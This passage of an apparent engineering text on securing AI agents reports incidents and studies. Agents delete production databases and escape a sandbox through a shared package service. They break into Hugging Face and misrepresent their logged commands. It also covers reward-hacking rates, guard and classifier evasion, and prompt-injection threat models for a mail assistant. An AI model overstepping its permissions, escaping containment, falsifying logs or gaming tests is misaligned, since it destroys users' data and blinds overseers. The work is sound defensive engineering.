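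Rabanser and colleagues designed the overall score, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, to be separate from accuracy. Newer models still fail less often, and they broke the customer-service rules much less often. The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, because half of the original benchmark's tasks had faulty answers or instructions.

### Different answers to the same input

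Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, so that the software always took the highest-scoring token, but results still varied between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this variation to rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

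A model computes a score for each possible next token using an enormous number of additions. To save time, a server processes requests from many users in one batch, and the batch size affects how it groups the additions and so how the results are rounded. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can receive slightly different scores at different times. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, the difference may change which one the model chooses, and the rest of its output builds on that choice.

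The lab gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that their grouping no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a program for running models.

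Identical answers help engineers reproduce a failed test or reconstruct an incident, but the answers can still be wrong. A deterministic model that deletes the wrong folder will delete it every time it gets the same input.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 an AI assistant from Replit, whose service writes and runs software for its users, deleted a production database, the live database a business depends on. Rabanser and colleagues note that the assistant had been instructed not to do this, but its access permissions still allowed it.

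A similar case in April 2026 is better documented. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent found a credential mismatch and "fixed" it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token could be used to delete volumes. The volume held the production data and the recent backups.

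Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, which eventually got its data back. Some details of the agent's reasoning come from its own explanation afterwards, which is weak evidence of what caused its actions.

The case combines error with goal-directed action, because the agent was wrong about what the volume contained and also went looking for a credential when it met an obstacle. Crane put more of the blame on the systems around the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* lists his complaints: Railway's interface let a single call wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the data, and tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach production from the test environment. An employee with the same token could have done the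 same damage by mistake.

### Designing for recovery

Each of Crane's complaints suggests a measure that works even if nobody predicted the mistake. The most useful is to make actions reversible. A delete command can hide the data at once and erase it a week later, provided the agent can't shorten the delay. Dana's assistant can move mail to a folder that it has no permission to empty. An email can't be recalled once someone has read it, but the software can hold outgoing mail for ten minutes so that Dana can stop it.

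Test credentials should not work in production, and the agent should not be able to find production credentials in the files it reads. Backups belong in a separate account where the production system can add them but not delete them. Otherwise one compromised component or one wrong action can destroy both the data and its backups.

Limits on rate and scope put a ceiling on the damage. If the software allows $r$ deletions per minute and people take $t$ minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent, the loss is at most

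$$L = r \cdot t$$

A limit of 20 deletions a minute still allows 600 records to be lost if people take half an hour to react. The limit has to count records rather than calls. PocketOS lost everything in one call, so a limit of 20 calls a minute would not have helped, and nobody had time to intervene in the nine seconds it took.

Failing closed means that an action does not go ahead if the check on it fails. If the policy service crashes or the log can't record an entry, the software blocks further changes until someone has repaired it. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, and it reduces availability. For Dana, that means a late reply. Stopping an agent that controls a cooling system could be dangerous, so the designer has to define a safe state, such as leaving the cooling on.

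Retries can also do damage. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may pay again. Payment systems prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and processing that number only once. The software should derive the number from the invoice, because a model that repeats the call might supply a new one. Pan and colleagues also recommend circuit breakers, which cut off a component after repeated failures, and kill switches, which let someone stop an agent immediately.

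These measures limit the damage from both random and systematic errors. They protect against goal-directed action only if the agent cannot reach the backups, the limits or the log.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well several OpenAI models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages. Agents used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no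 effect on its customers' data.

The research organisation METR sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to investigate. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read some 1,300 very long transcripts, so the finer details are less certain than the scale. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure.

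No attacker directed any of this. Each task was to retrieve a secret string by exploiting a particular flaw, and some were impossible because nobody could exploit that flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI describes attempts to find solutions online as a primary cause of the incident. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked. The accounts are compatible, because many agents already had their secret string but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the information they broke into Hugging Face's servers to find could not have raised their scores.

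Agents also influenced one another through messages. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then treated another agent's "GO" as authorisation. Others refused to take part. Byzantine fault tolerance assumes a maximum number of faulty components, but here that number grew as agents recruited one another.

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, users should share as little machinery as possible. The agents shared the package service, which gave them a place to leave messages even though they were supposed to be isolated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies further failures. OpenAI had blocked direct connections to the internet, but the package service would make requests on an agent's behalf, so the boundary lacked complete mediation. Agents that needed only to install packages could make arbitrary requests, which violated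 least privilege. The service was also a confused deputy, although no outsider had tricked it.

The containment had been failing for some time. By OpenAI's timeline, an agent left the first message on 12 May and another reached the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the package service in July did not recognise its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs.

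Agents also tampered with the evidence of what they had done. METR found small-scale misrepresentations of the agent's commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A log is useful against goal-directed action only if software outside the agent's reach records what the agent did.

An agent that earns credit only for a solution has no acceptable way to finish an impossible task. OpenAI now trains models to identify broken tasks and stop safely, and Pan and colleagues would count a justified refusal to answer as reliable behaviour. Dana's assistant should be able to report that the attachment is too large and let her decide what to do next.

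### How often models game a test

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker measures it in 25 scenarios, with these results according to UA.News and Fakti:

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

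Differences this large are unlikely to be chance, but 25 scenarios are too few to show that the 0.8% rate holds for other tasks. The ranking also differs from the prompt injection ranking, where two Gemini 4 models did best. The comparison is loose because those are different models from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Still, a company can't assume that a developer whose models resist prompt injection also does well at keeping them to the intended task. A low rate of gaming tests also doesn't show that an agent would stay inside a sandbox.

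### Whether containment can hold

The incident is good evidence for some researchers' conclusion that a sufficiently capable model will escape from anything meant to confine it. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's timeline dates its rebuild of the package service to 8 July, and it has agents regaining internet access and restoring their message board the same day. Engineers who close one route at a time will struggle to contain agents that keep searching for others.

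*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident shows incomplete mediation and does not prove that containment is inherently ineffective. This describes the failure fairly, but the same reply could be made after any escape, because every escape uses a route that someone failed to block. The reply can count as evidence for containment only if it identifies in advance which designs would hold.

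A stronger design could give each agent its own read-only copy of approved packages, with no network connection and nothing shared with other agents. An agent that exploited an unknown flaw in that copy would gain control of a program that can't contact anyone. The isolation software could still have flaws, but it is a smaller target than a general-purpose package service. Nobody has shown that such a design would hold against the most capable models, and the paper acknowledges that building and validating one is difficult.

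Containment doesn't have to hold indefinitely if someone responds when it starts to fail. OpenAI had 46 days to respond between the first unauthorised internet access and the first code execution on Hugging Face's servers. After the rebuild in July, the agents needed only three days. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it plans to automate shutdown.

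A model's behaviour affects how strong its containment must be. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times rarer. The evaluations had run without those protections, and without the monitoring of models' written reasoning that OpenAI already used on much of its other work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, although it improved that monitoring with knowledge of the incident. Tests that deliberately remove a model's safeguards need stronger isolation and closer monitoring than a finished product does, and the July 2026 evaluations had too little of both.

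## Redundancy and models that check other models

An engineer who can't make a component reliable can run several copies of it, or have another component check its work. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), John von Neumann considered machines in which any part might send a wrong signal. He showed that such a machine can still compute reliably if several copies of each part do the same work and the machine passes on the majority signal, provided that the parts fail rarely enough and independently.

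Suppose three components each give a wrong answer with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when two or three of them are wrong, which has probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If errors are independent, a majority vote among three runs reduces an error rate of 10% to 2.8%. But voting increases the error rate if it is already above 50%. If Dana's assistant misreads a British supplier's dates nine times out of ten, the vote gives the wrong date 97.2% of the time.

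Von Neumann allowed for errors in the voting mechanism too. If it reverses the result with probability 1%, the final error rate is 3.7% instead of 2.8%, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 1%. Ordinary software should therefore count the votes where possible, because a model that reads three answers and picks the best one adds its own errors to the result.

### Separate work, shared mistakes

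In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on software. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without working together. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Most programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently.

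The programmers didn't have to copy from each other for this to happen, because some inputs are harder than others. If $p(x)$ is the chance that a program fails on input $x$, and $\bar p$ is the average of $p(x)$ over all inputs, then two separately written programs both fail with probability

$$\mathbb{E}[p(x)^2] = \bar p^{\,2} + \text{Var}(p(x))$$

Suppose programs fail on 1% of easy inputs and 41% of hard ones, and a tenth of all inputs are hard. Each program fails on 5% of inputs overall. Two programs would both fail on about 1.7% of inputs, compared with 0.25% if difficulty didn't vary.

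Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
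| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

This measure matters for voting because wrong answers form a majority only if they agree. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of résumés and job descriptions for fit.

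Models may agree on some wrong answers because question writers choose ones that look plausible, or because a few official answers are mistaken. But these causes do not easily explain why, on the HELM leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. A company that buys models from two suppliers may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

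### Voting through a million steps

Voting can still work very well on a suitable task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses voting, and tests it on the Towers of Hanoi with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

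Each call to the model received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to produce one move and the resulting position. The software kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a wrong answer appears with probability $p$ and the right one otherwise, the wrong one reaches a lead of $k$ votes first with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

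With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a required lead of three, the chance of an error is about one in a billion per move. The chance of any error in the whole solution is then about 0.1%, compared with about 65% if the required lead were two.

These results depended on how the task was set up. The steps were tiny, the researchers supplied the strategy, and the model's most likely answer was correct at every step. Correct answers also matched exactly, so the software could count them, whereas two good replies to a supplier would rarely use the same words.

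The errors also had to be nearly independent. In a preliminary test, the model attempted 10,000 moves twice and never failed on the same move both times. But on the full puzzle, some moves were much harder than others, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers were often wrong in related ways. Discarding these answers, rather than repairing their format, reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

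An ordinary program can solve the puzzle without errors, as the researchers acknowledge. Their experiment shows that voting can remove random errors from long tasks of this kind, but it did not include an attacker. If a supplier's email contains an injection, every copy of Dana's assistant reads it, so the votes may all be wrong for the same reason.

### Guards in layers

A guard model checks the inputs, outputs or actions of another model. Companies often use several, on the reasoning that one will catch what another misses. If three guards each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, all three miss only

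$$0.05^3 = 0.000125 = 0.0125\%$$

Now suppose that two of those five percentage points are attacks that all three miss. The stack then lets through at least 2% of attacks, about 160 times as many. More guards of the same kind won't reduce that 2%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this on 560 actions that a guard should block, such as destructive commands. Four guards, which Yang calls judges, were language models from two companies. A fifth was a set of 174 fixed patterns that ordinary software compared with the text of each action.

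| Pair of guards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed patterns and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge therefore caught only about half of what the first one missed, while the fixed patterns caught nearly nine tenths. Pairing judges from different companies brought no clear advantage. Yang also tried adding rules for cloud services to the fixed patterns. The new rules cut the patterns' misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a stack with three judges had let through, because the judges already caught the actions those rules covered.

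Fixed patterns aren't good guards on their own. They missed 52.9% of 87 actions from areas the standard rules didn't cover. Yang stresses that failing to detect a correlation doesn't prove independence, and that nobody was adapting attacks to these guards. Someone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them. Still, for a company that already has one model judge, the results favour adding a different kind of check rather than a second judge.

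A judge's miss rate also depends on whether the test counts a referral to a person as a catch. One of Yang's judges missed only 1.4% of the actions if requests for human review counted, but 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure is realistic only if the reviewer stops the action, and people who review many requests often don't.

For two guards that miss shares $a$ and $b$ of attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that gets past both as

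$$ab + r\,s_a s_b$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their misses, and $s_a = \sqrt{a - a^2}$ and $s_b = \sqrt{b - b^2}$ are the standard deviations of the guards' results, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. For Yang's two judges, $r$ is about 0.43. But this number describes one collection of attacks. An attacker has no use for an input that only one guard misses, and so looks for inputs that all of them miss. Once the attacker finds one, the other 98% of attacks that the stack would stop no longer matter.

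Researchers have defeated layered guards for language models, much as Nasr and colleagues defeated single defences. A company therefore has to test the whole stack against an attacker trying to get past every guard. In tests on small, older models, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that calculations based on separate tests of each guard underestimated how many attacks would get through the stack. In one test, the calculations also predicted that the stack would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

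### When most alarms are false

A guard with a 1% false alarm rate sounds accurate, but attacks may be much rarer than that. Suppose a guard detects 99% of hostile documents, raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and one document in 10,000 is hostile. In a million documents:

| | Documents | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about 1%. If the software blocks every flagged document, it blocks about 100 harmless ones for each hostile one. If it sends them to Dana, she sees about 100 false alarms for every real one and soon learns to dismiss the alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, with detection still at 99%.

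Adding guards can increase false alarms. If any of three guards can block a document and their false alarms are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate for each becomes almost 3% for the three together. Requiring two guards to agree before blocking a document reduces false alarms but lets through more attacks.

The engineer can also change what the guard checks. Most tool calls are harmless, and fixed rules can approve the safest ones so that the guard checks only those that could do damage. Dangerous calls then make up a larger share of what it checks, so a larger share of its alarms are real. False alarms also matter less if the agent can respond by trying a safer method, because then nobody has to review them.

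### A probabilistic reference monitor

Christodorescu and colleagues object to using a learned guard as a reference monitor. Such a monitor might correctly refuse unauthorised access 99% of the time, but an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. Engineers also cannot prove that it will always enforce the policy, although they can for some conventional mechanisms.

Ordinary software can satisfy one of Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor by ensuring that every action goes through the guard. But nobody can analyse the guard's weights completely, and an attacker may be able to influence its decision through the text it reads. If an action needs only the guard's approval, the guard is part of the trusted computing base, along with any weakness it has.

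The case for learned guards is that fixed rules can't express every distinction that matters. Anthropic describes an internal request for read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control, and a guard blocked the assignment because the role went far beyond the request. An administrator might have a legitimate reason to assign the same role at another time, so a rule that always forbids it would be too strict. A rule that compares the role with the request would have to interpret the request.

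Guards also make attacks harder. An attacker's text has to both hijack the agent and get the resulting action past the guard, and wording that helps with one may hinder the other. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, injections succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with full access, and in 5.83% when Codex used its automatic review mode. OpenAI has since released a new version of that mode, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

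A guard that misses many attacks can still reveal that someone is attacking. If it has a 50% chance of missing each attack, independently of the others, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 20 attempts. Counting alarms per sender also helps distinguish attacks from false alarms. With a 1% false alarm rate, a harmless sender has less than a 2% chance of triggering two or more alarms in 20 messages, while the attacker would trigger about ten. The alarms help only if someone responds to them, and they won't reveal an attacker who practises on a private copy of the system.

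### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode combines fixed rules with learned guards. The rules let the agent read files and search text without further checks. They also let it change files inside the project folder, where version control keeps earlier versions. Most other actions, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes outside the project, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them.

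The classifier works in two stages. A quick check leans towards blocking, and only if it flags an action does the model reason about the action before making the final decision. Anthropic published these figures for the original version:

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary calls | Misses on 52 real cases of overreach | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
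| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage removes false alarms but adds misses. For a programmer whose agent makes 300 calls a day that auto mode checks, wrong blocks fall from about 25 a day to about one. Anthropic accepted more misses so that people would leave the tool switched on.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. An instruction hidden in a web page therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent's explanation of why an action is safe can't influence it. This also makes the classifier and the agent more likely to fail on different inputs, although attacker text can still reach the classifier if the agent copies it into a command. A separate guard scans tool results for injections and adds a warning to the agent's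 context window when it finds something suspicious.

The classifier's input leaves out tool results, so if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the agent found the job's number in a real search or made it up. When the classifier blocks an action, it returns a reason and the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

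In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have lowered the miss rate slightly, from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. An attentive expert might catch many more of the commands that auto mode misses.

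The Trajectory Labs test provides limited evidence that auto mode stops prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode, but attacks on Anthropic's latest models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the guards had almost nothing left to stop. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against auto mode itself.

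Apollo Research, an AI safety company, looked for weaknesses in auto mode. Anthropic used its findings to strengthen the classifier, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. An update that improves a learned classifier overall can still make it miss attacks it used to catch, so engineers have to repeat the old tests after every update.

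Willison accepted that auto mode is better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Later in August 2026 he reported an attack by Johann Rehberger that used a disguised Python module and, according to Rehberger, worked 80% of the time. Auto mode allowed the command that started the malicious program. In a few runs, Claude then detected the compromise and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command.

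The classifier's restricted input may have contributed to this. Claude could read the output that revealed the compromise, while the classifier normally receives no tool output. Without that evidence, an order to stop a running program can look destructive. The designer could avoid the problem with a fixed rule that lets the agent stop programs it started. The designer could also give people a way to shut down the whole session that doesn't depend on the classifier.

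### Jobs for a guard and jobs for a rule

A fixed rule suits a limit that someone can state in terms the software can check, particularly if a single violation would be unacceptable. Such limits include keeping the price list inside the company, sending payments only to accounts on file, and preventing the agent from writing outside its folder or changing its own permissions. A learned guard adds nothing essential to these limits, and if it replaced the rule, violations that were certain to be refused would only probably be refused.

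Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve actions in the "hard deny" category, which includes sending code or secrets to outside parties. But this protection works only if the classifier puts the action in that category. A sandbox without access to outside addresses blocks the transfer however the classifier labels it. Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in a container or virtual machine, with restricted network access and no credentials within reach.

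A guard is more useful when the decision depends on meaning and an occasional miss is tolerable. It can check whether Dana's draft answers the supplier's question or whether a deletion goes beyond what she asked for, and it can pick which of a thousand log entries a person should read first. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, even when auto mode is on.

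The guard's authority matters as much as its accuracy. If it can only block actions that the fixed rules allow, an attacker who fools it still can't do anything the rules forbid, although a faulty guard may block legitimate actions. If its approval can override a rule, an attacker only has to fool the guard to get past that rule. For Dana's assistant, a guard could hold back a reply that seems to promise an unrealistic delivery date, but it should not be able to add a recipient or release the price list.

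## Threat modelling, testing and maintaining a system that contains a model

Rules and guards protect only the routes someone thought to cover. Engineers look for the others by building a threat model before release. They have to revisit it afterwards, because a system that contains a machine-learning model can change even when its code doesn't.

### Following the data through the mail assistant

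For Dana's assistant, the engineer starts by drawing every path that data takes:

```text
standing instructions --+
Dana's request ---------+--> context window --> model --> agent software
tool results -----------+                                     |
     ^                                                        |
     +---- read inbox, search documents <---------------------+

|
           internet <---- send email <------------------------+
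           Dana's screen <---- final answer <-----------------+
```

Tool results go back into the context window, so text from one email can influence every later step. The engineer then notes who can write to each input, including the software and the model.

| Input | Who can write to it |
| --- | --- |
| Standing instructions | the developers, and anyone who can change their configuration files |
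| Dana's request | Dana, and the author of anything she pastes into it |
| Inbox | anyone with an email address |
| Company documents | staff, and outsiders whose CVs, contracts and forms the staff save there |
| Agent software | its developers, and the publishers of every package it uses |
| Model weights | the model's developer, and to some extent the authors of its training data |

Company documents are easy to misjudge. A folder that only staff can change may still hold hundreds of files that strangers wrote.

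Next, the engineer treats the model as a process that an attacker may steer. Once the context window contains text from an untrusted source, the engineer assumes that the attacker can choose the next tool call and all its arguments, which avoids having to guess which malicious wording would work. The engineer then lists the worst use an attacker could make of each path and puts a control on that path in ordinary code.

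| Path | Worst use | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read inbox | fetch a password-reset link or a confidential thread | return only messages from the supplier Dana is answering |
| Search documents | find the price list | search only the delivery schedules |
| Send email | mail the price list out, or send colleagues false bank details in Dana's name | reply only to that supplier's address on file, in plain text, once Dana has read the draft |
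| Final answer | load an image whose address contains private data | encode the answer and load no outside images |

The software has to use Dana's own actions, such as which message she has open, to identify the supplier she is answering. If the model supplied the name, an attacker could change the limit.

Tools also need to be checked in combination. Suppose an attacker requests a password reset for Dana's account with another company, then sends an injection that makes the assistant read the reset message and forward the link. Reading and sending mail are both routine, but together they give the attacker the account. An injection could also make the assistant mail a copy of the injection to colleagues whose assistants would read it. The limits in the table block both attacks.

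An agent should not be able to choose the address to which its credentials are sent. In an SC Media article, the security company Sophos describes a common arrangement in which a proxy adds the password to a request after the agent has written it. If the agent chooses the address, a hijacked agent can direct the request and the password to an attacker's server. Sophos recommends a separate program that holds the password, builds the whole request and contacts only permitted addresses, so that the agent chooses only the tool and its parameters.

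Some risk remains. For example, Dana may overlook a false promise when she reads the draft reply. David C advises telling whoever owns this risk that no product will remove it.

### What a standard analysis would have missed

STRIDE, a long-established checklist from Microsoft, stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action that no record can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Suppose an analyst applies it to the same diagram but assumes the model simply carries out Dana's requests.

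| Category | What the analyst finds | What the analyst misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | an email with a forged sender | a genuine email with text that imitates Dana's instructions |
| Tampering | someone changing a document without permission | a permitted edit that adds an instruction for the model |
| Repudiation | no record of who sent a message | a record that names Dana when a stranger's text prompted the message |
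| Information disclosure | a search that returns files Dana may not read | a file Dana may read, leaving in an email she may send |
| Denial of service | a flood of mail | one email that sets off a long series of expensive model calls |
| Elevation of privilege | a bug that gives a user administrator rights | a stranger using Dana's rights while every permission check passes |

Every threat in the right-hand column fits a STRIDE category. Analysts miss these threats when they assume that the component does what its designer intended, and would find most of them by treating the model as hostile. But STRIDE covers only attacks, so analysts also need a separate review of what happens when the model makes a mistake, such as misreading a date or uploading a file to the wrong place.

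### What the published frameworks add

Engineers can use published frameworks to check a threat model for gaps. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten categories of risk, from hijacked goals to rogue agents, and gives a real incident for most of them. The categories overlap because some are causes and others are consequences. According to Help Net Security, OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten. The list puts the Replit database deletion under rogue agents, but excessive permissions were just as much to blame, so a team that looked under only one heading could miss part of the remedy.

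OWASP published a new edition of its older list, for language model applications, in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that this list treats the model as a component, while the agentic list treats it as an actor. Dana's assistant needs both lists. The rankings are a poor guide to any particular product. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in the new edition, even though OWASP widened the category's scope.

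MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems. The training organisation EC-Council counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes monthly releases and a filter that separates mature threats from emerging ones, which helps a team decide what to test first. ATLAS now overlaps with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. The October 2026 edition of ATT&CK added techniques that target or use AI (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

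NIST's AI 100-2, last revised in 2025, is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that gives engineers a common vocabulary. NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. An overlay for agents could, for example, require the reference monitor control, which none of the standard baselines includes. NIST had aimed to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. On 20 October, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI, not agents. NIST renamed the project, formerly COSAiS, because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use.

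ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned its specification TS 104 223 into a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish the new standard and withdraw conflicting ones. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) sets out 13 principles that run from design to disposal, including supply-chain security, testing, updates and monitoring. The principles are a useful check on an organisation's processes, but they are too general to determine design details such as which address an assistant may write to.

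ETSI (2026) calls AI a distinct security challenge that needs some novel measures, while NIST adapts existing controls. ETSI also keeps established practice, so the difference is partly one of emphasis. ETSI's standard cites the 2023 edition of NIST's AI 100-2, while NIST's overlays draw on the 2025 edition. OWASP's August list maps its risks to nine other frameworks, but not to AI 100-2 or the ETSI standard.

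### Testing with and without the model

Testers can use the list of worst uses to test the software without the model. They replace the model with a short script that outputs the worst tool calls, such as one that mails the price list to an unknown address, and check that the software refuses each one. The script removes the model's randomness, so any call that gets through is a bug. Engineers can run this test after every code change.

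Tests with the real model measure how often it completes ordinary tasks, follows injected instructions or exceeds its own instructions. These rates take many runs to estimate. The team should keep them separate from the results of testing the surrounding software, because a low injection rate doesn't compensate for software that would send the price list if the model output a request to do so.

A regression suite is a set of tests that developers rerun after a change to check whether anything that used to work has broken. They normally run it when the code changes. For Dana's assistant, they also have to run it when the provider updates the model or a guard, and when someone edits the standing instructions or a tool's description.

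Version pinning means requesting one fixed version of a model rather than whichever is newest. It stops the provider from replacing the model without notice, as long as the provider doesn't change the pinned version itself. To reproduce a test, the company also needs a record of the instructions, tool descriptions, sampling settings and guard version.

A newer model may resist attacks much better than a pinned older one, as Claude Opus 5 did in Anthropic's coding test, and providers retire old versions. Pinning is therefore best used to gain time for testing. The company can give the new model copies of real requests, without letting it act, and compare its proposed tool calls with the old model's.

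The old and new models should be compared case by case. Suppose each resists 95 of 100 test attacks, but they fail on different ones. The new model then fails on five attacks that the old one resisted, although the score hasn't changed. Claude Code's auto mode likewise began to miss a few attacks after an update that improved it overall.

A flaw in a model's behaviour also can't be patched in one place. A programmer who finds a faulty permission check can correct that line and look up what else depends on it, but no single line or weight makes a model follow the instructions in a particular email. Retraining adjusts weights throughout the model, so it may stop the reported wording from working but not a paraphrase, and it may change unrelated behaviour. Dana's company usually can't retrain the model. It can reword the assistant's instructions or add a filter, both with uncertain effects,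 or it can remove a permission and verify exactly what the assistant can no longer do.

### Whether a successful injection is a vulnerability

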